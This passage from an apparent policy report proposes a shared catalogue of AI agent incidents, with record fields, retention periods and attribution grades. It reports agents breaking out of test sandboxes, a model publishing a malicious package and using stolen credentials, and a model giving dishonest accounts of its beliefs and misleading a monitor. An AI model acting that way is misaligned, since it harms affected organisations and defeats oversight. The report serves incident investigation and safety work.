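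| US practices | Organisations training or evaluating advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | Public details "as early as feasible" | Affected parties, NIST and NSA; CISA if the law requires | Details, where appropriate | None beyond existing law |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Information in three categories | None published | Other members | Very little | Voluntary agreement |
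| Singapore pilot | Countries and others that volunteer | Categories still to be agreed | Not set | Participants | Not set | None |

None of these schemes gives anyone the power to demand a transcript or to check a company's report against one. They also don't limit the penalties for a company that reports early and candidly, so its lawyers could advise against joining any of them. Nor can they make a developer search its old records, which is how most of the quieter intrusions were found.

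No scheme reliably brings together the two organisations that hold the evidence, the developer whose agent broke in and the organisation whose systems it entered. The developers are in the Forum. Hugging Face is in the alliance, where it can describe what happened on its own servers but not the agents' reasoning. Services Australia has no place in the Forum and, as a government agency, could only observe SAFE. It would still depend on a developer to find the intrusion and write to the right address.

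## What would each record in a shared catalogue have to contain?

News reports can't supply much of the information a shared catalogue would need. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, built from public sources. The catalogue has a field for the tools each agent had access to, but the entry is "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources contained no information on whether any safeguard worked.

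### What investigators need to find a cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors are present wherever the agent runs, such as its training, standing instructions or the code around the model. Contextual factors are specific to one use of the agent, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though calling them cognitive doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

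One incident can involve all three, and each would need a different fix. In the case of Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, Anthropic's decision to drop some training exercises may have been a system factor. The open internet connection and the prompt's false statement that there was none were contextual factors. The model made an error of understanding when it mistook real security scanners for scripted characters.

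Each kind of cause also leaves different evidence. Prompts and web pages help identify contextual factors, while change logs and training documents help identify system factors. Timestamped records of the model's reasoning and actions can help with all three. Ezell and colleagues propose that every report name the exact model and system version, describe the tools and include redacted logs. They also propose that developers keep the complete logs and training documents, and give investigators a way to run the same model again.

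*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. It is about agents that an attacker has compromised, but it suggests that its way of describing an agent could also suit the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Its list has 17 elements, including the agent's messages, the data the agent read and wrote, and the access tokens it used.

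Their most useful idea is to record separately what an agent's design allowed and what the agent did. For example, a company may intend a person to approve each step, but that person may have switched approval off. A record would also separate the tools an agent could use from those it used. They compare this with Android apps, which often request permissions they don't need. Network access isn't on their list, but many of the 2026 incidents depended on the same kind of gap.

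The experts did not settle which items should be compulsory. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a form can be burdensome enough to cause failures of its own.

### Rules for evidence

Kumar and colleagues' registry has good rules for deciding what to believe. Each record needs at least one source that the team has retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. The team set aside 52 leads that failed this test and leaves them out of its statistics. If a source doesn't mention a safeguard, the team records it as "unknown", not "none".

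The team started with 602 candidates. Software looked for shared sources, quotations, dates and similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. The team then merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. The registry also separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible. Harm occurred in 184 of the records (38%), but Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects what people publish rather than how risky agents are.

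The labels are less certain than the sources. One curator assigned or approved them, and the second reviewer could see the curator's choices, so nobody has measured whether two people working separately would agree.

The registry's makers also have a commercial interest. The paper acknowledges that its authors' employer sells security products for agents, and that a correction process independent of the employer was not yet running. According to the Agent Incident Registry (2026) website, anyone who wants to reuse the data must first contact Enkrypt AI, which holds the copyright, although an open licence is planned. AI developers would probably not send confidential records to a catalogue run on those terms, but a neutral operator could apply the registry's rules just as well.

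### One incident or many?

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the unsolved problems, including whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, and how to count a model that does a little harm in each of many places. Kumar and colleagues' registry gives a whole campaign one record, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one deleted database.

The catalogue could keep separate records for flaws and incidents, as cybersecurity does. An incident record could cover one run, or several runs of the same task that reached the same organisation. Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs would then count as one incident, and Google's three runs as three. A flaw record would link incidents with a common cause.

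Flaw records would also cover small harms spread across many sites. Suppose a released agent leaves junk notes on 5,000 small wikis, and each administrator spends ten minutes deleting them. The cleanup takes more than 800 hours in total, but no single wiki has a serious incident. One flaw record could give the number of sites and the total cleanup time, and link to separate incident records for any wikis that had more serious damage.

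### A proposed record

The table lists 15 fields. "Papers" means at least one of the four papers already proposes collecting the information. "New" fields are synthesised from the 2026 cases, and "part new" fields extend something in the papers. "Restricted" details would go only to the catalogue's staff, the affected organisation and the authorities.

| Field | Contents | Reason | Access | Origin |
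| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier and links | Permanent number; links to updates, flaws and related incidents | Prevents double counting | Public | Papers |
| Unit counted | Numbers of runs, agents, systems, organisations and people | Allows fair comparisons | Public | Part new |
| Model and version | Developer, exact version, whether released | Shows whether incidents involved the same model | Public, with a fixed code for unreleased models | Papers |
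| Instructions | Task and limits, in the original words | Shows which limits were explicit | Key passages public; full prompt restricted | Papers |
| Network access | Intended access, actual access, reason for any difference | Separates accidents from escapes | Public | New |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | Shows how far the case applies to released products | Public | Papers |
| Operator and evaluator | Who ran the agent; who built the test | Reveals shared suppliers | Public | New |
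| Systems and actions | Access gained; data read, changed or deleted | Helps owners repair the damage | Summary public; names and unfixed flaws restricted | Papers |
| Harm | Actual harm and foreseeable harm, separately | Separates damage from luck | Summary public; personal details restricted | Papers |
| Detection | Who noticed first, and how | Shows which monitoring works | Public | New |
| Four dates | Start, detection, notice to the affected organisation, publication | Separates slow detection from slow disclosure | Public | Part new |
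| Search | Runs searched, method, known gaps | Shows how hard the company looked | Public | New |
| Cause | Each explanation, with its author, date and confidence | Preserves changes of mind | Public | Part new |
| Outside evidence | What outsiders saw, and what the company refused | Shows how much depends on the company's word | Public | New |
| Fixes | What changed, when, and who checked | Lets others copy a repair | Public once safe | Part new |

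Nobody could fill in the whole record in the first week. Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template links a first report to follow-up and final reports. At each stage, reporters provide only what they can reasonably know, and they mark dates and several other entries as known, estimated or unknown. A catalogue could collect the model, instructions, network settings and safeguards in the first report, and the cause in a later one.

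Companies may resist the search field most, because they would have to admit how little they had examined. Without that field, though, readers couldn't interpret a company's incident total.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that an "end date", which the European Commission asks for, could mean the day the harm stopped or the day someone repaired the system. The proposed record therefore omits the end date and lists the repair date under fixes.

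### What to keep, and for how long

Much of the evidence should stay with the organisations that hold it. Investigators would need the full transcript, the prompts, the software that ran the agent, the settings and a working copy of the model for replays and follow-up questions.

Retention periods are often too short. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some OpenAI and Anthropic customers have agreements that the company will store nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

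EU law requires operators of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues think that may be too short to catch an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually. The limit would also have been too short for Anthropic's January break-in, which the company found in August. These periods would give investigators more time:

| Material | Who keeps it | Proposed minimum |
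| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts and network logs of hacking tests, and of other runs with a possible route to the internet | Operator | Two years |
| All evidence from a run that caused an incident, including the model | Operator and developer | Two years after the final report |
| Logs of the systems the agent reached | Affected organisation | From notice until the final report |
| Restricted parts of the record | Catalogue | Five years after the final report |
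| Public record, with all earlier versions | Catalogue | Permanently |

None of the papers sets these periods. Two years is more than double the longest gap in the known cases, which was about ten months between the possible agent activity in November 2025 and Transluce's report on it. The rule has to cover tests that were meant to be offline, because in Anthropic's cases nobody knew the connection was open.

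Storage would be expensive, but a company might not need every transcript in full. In its wider search, Anthropic used signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, to decide which transcripts to examine closely. A company could apply the same test when deciding what to store, keeping all network logs but full transcripts only where those logs showed outside contact. It would also have to keep logs from shared internal services, because OpenAI's agents got out through one, the package service Artifactory, and a log of the agents' own connections might have shown only an internal address.

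Transcripts may also contain data that an agent stole. The operator should keep this data encrypted and separate, and tell the data's owner that it still has a copy.

### The malicious package, recorded twice

The next table fills in the proposed record from Anthropic's announcement of 30 July and revises it from the report of 9 September.

| Field | 30 July | 9 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links | Two other incidents in Irregular's tests | Three others |
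| Unit | One run; 15 systems ran the package; one company's infrastructure entered | No change |
| Model | Claude Mythos 5; exact version not given | No change |
| Instructions | Told it was in a simulation with no internet; no limits on where to search | No change |
| Network | Meant to be closed; open by mistake | Adds the route: credentials that the model found during the task |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters and monitoring off; safety training in place | Adds tests of which safeguards would have worked |
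| Operator and evaluator | Anthropic; Irregular | No change |
| Systems and actions | Malicious package published; credentials stolen and used | Three versions of the package; a live database entered |
| Harm | Hostile code on 15 systems; one company's credentials taken | All 15 systems believed to belong to security companies |
| Detection | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic later found the run | No change |
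| Four dates | Start: April or later. Detection: 24 July. Notice: from 27 July, incomplete. Publication: 30 July | Notice complete, date not given |
| Search | 141,006 runs; method not described | About 481 million transcripts, in two stages; first search had missed some |
| Cause | Anthropic: closer to an operational failure than to misalignment | Anthropic: biased reasoning and recklessness; no single root cause found |
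| Outside evidence | None yet; talks with METR | Transcript public; METR agreement signed, no findings yet |
| Fixes | More monitoring and supplier checks planned | New monitors, tests and supplier rules in place |

Ten of the 15 fields changed in under six weeks. A company that revises its web page can leave readers with two conflicting accounts, or with only the later one. The catalogue record would keep the July explanation, with its date and a note that Anthropic had replaced it. It would label both explanations "potential", because METR had reported nothing by September.

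The safeguards entry became much more useful after Anthropic tested the filters from its released model, Claude Fable 5, on the transcript. The filters would have stopped the session within the first 7,000 tokens (small pieces of text), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A separate filter for coding agents would have refused 66% of the model's actions. Another developer could use these figures to decide which protections to leave on during tests.

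As of September, Anthropic had not given the day of the attack, the exact model version or the cost to the companies involved, and none of those companies had published its own account. PyPI's upload records could probably show the time to the minute. The name of the company whose database the model entered would belong in the restricted part of the record.

This incident shows why the detection field needs some detail. PyPI's automated security systems detected a bad package within an hour, but nobody connected it with an AI agent until Anthropic read the transcript. If PyPI had been able to file a partial record, Anthropic might have had a record to match with the transcript.

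### Finding incidents with a common cause

With records like this from every developer, anyone could search for incidents that share an evaluator or a configuration error. The table shows what three searches would return, based on facts that are already public.

| Search | Matches | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular built the test | Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three, Meta's one and one of OpenAI's | None of these |
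| Internet access open by mistake | Anthropic's four and, by its own account, Meta's | Google's three and OpenAI's one |
| A fictional company shared a real one's name | One of Anthropic's, Google's three and OpenAI's one | Meta's |

The first search returns nine incidents from four developers, and no single developer's disclosure would give this list. Even Anthropic's September summary refers to the evaluator only as "the same evaluation partner", while SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* identifies it as Irregular. Because companies change their names, as Irregular has, the catalogue should also give each evaluator a permanent number.

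The second search depends on recording intended and actual access separately. A single yes-or-no field for internet access would group Anthropic's accidental connection, AISI's deliberate one and the OpenAI agents' breakout, even though Anthropic's cases call for a settings check, AISI's for a change of policy and OpenAI's for a stronger sandbox.

A catalogue could have helped from 24 July, when Anthropic identified its cases. It would not have prevented the first of these break-ins, because nobody had noticed any of them before then. Developers might have gained little, because Irregular warned its other customers within days. Outsiders would have gained more, since they didn't learn about Google's incidents until September. Searching the catalogue would matter most if a supplier had kept quiet, or if developers with different suppliers had made the same mistake.

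### Anonymity and dangerous details

An affected organisation may not want customers to know that an agent entered its systems. The catalogue could give the organisation a random number and keep its name in the restricted part. A code computed from the name would be unsafe, because anyone could compute the codes for a list of companies and look for a match.

Removing the victim's name may not be enough to hide its identity. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories instead of written accounts, with enough reports in each category that none stands out. That could work for thousands of incidents, but there are only a few dozen serious ones, so even "security company, package scanner, 2026" could identify the victim to anyone in the business. The victim should see the public summary before it is published and be able to ask for vaguer wording about itself, but it shouldn't be able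 to remove the developer's name, the dates or the type of failure.

Details of an unpatched flaw should stay restricted until its owner has fixed it, with a review date so that the restriction doesn't become permanent. AI agents could also read the public pages, as OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper, so a step-by-step account of a successful escape could help another agent.

The catalogue could become a target. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company's agent to force the company to file a report that reveals its secrets. A rival could also file crafted reports and compare them with published totals to work out what another company had reported. The catalogue's operator would need to check who is reporting and withhold totals based on very few cases.

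### Whose agent was it?

Each record needs separate entries for the model's developer, the operator and the evaluator, because the developer isn't always responsible for the run. AISI, for example, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5, and volunteers can run almost any public model. Each name also needs a grade for how strongly the evidence supports it.

An attribution should be labelled "confirmed" if the operator has acknowledged the run or the operator's logs match those of the affected organisation. "Probable" would suit Transluce's link between OpenAI and the probes of Australia's health statistics site, which rests on circumstantial evidence. The probes of the University of New Mexico's library would stay "unknown". A label inside a request, such as the "oai" that Transluce found in requests to the US Department of Education, is weak evidence by itself because anyone can add one.

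Stolen credentials are another problem because the victim's log shows the name of the account's real owner. Pustozerova and colleagues want records to trace who gave the agent its task and which identity it used for each action. Usually only the operator can say who gave the task. A company named in the catalogue as a probable operator should have a quick way to reply, and someone without a commercial interest should decide disputes.

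### Why the model's own account isn't enough

A transcript is good evidence of what an agent wrote but much weaker evidence of why it acted, as Anthropic's revised account of Mythos 5 showed. Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. When challenged in cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. At least some of those answers can't have been honest reports of what it believed.

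The model's working notes also affected its answers. Mythos 5 condensed its earlier work twice. Just before the second time, it almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Just afterwards, it acknowledged this in about 40% of answers. Operators should therefore keep every condensed version along with the full transcript, so that investigators can see what information the model had at each step.

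The record should describe the agent's actions first, then quote what it wrote, and put any judgement about its beliefs in the cause field. Investigators could also read the actions before the reasoning, because an agent's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

Figures from replays also need labels. AI models graded most of Anthropic's results, and the company could not check every grade by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between two conditions than in any single rate. An entry such as "stopped in 90% of replays" should record who or what graded the replays, where in the run they began, and what happened without the change being tested.
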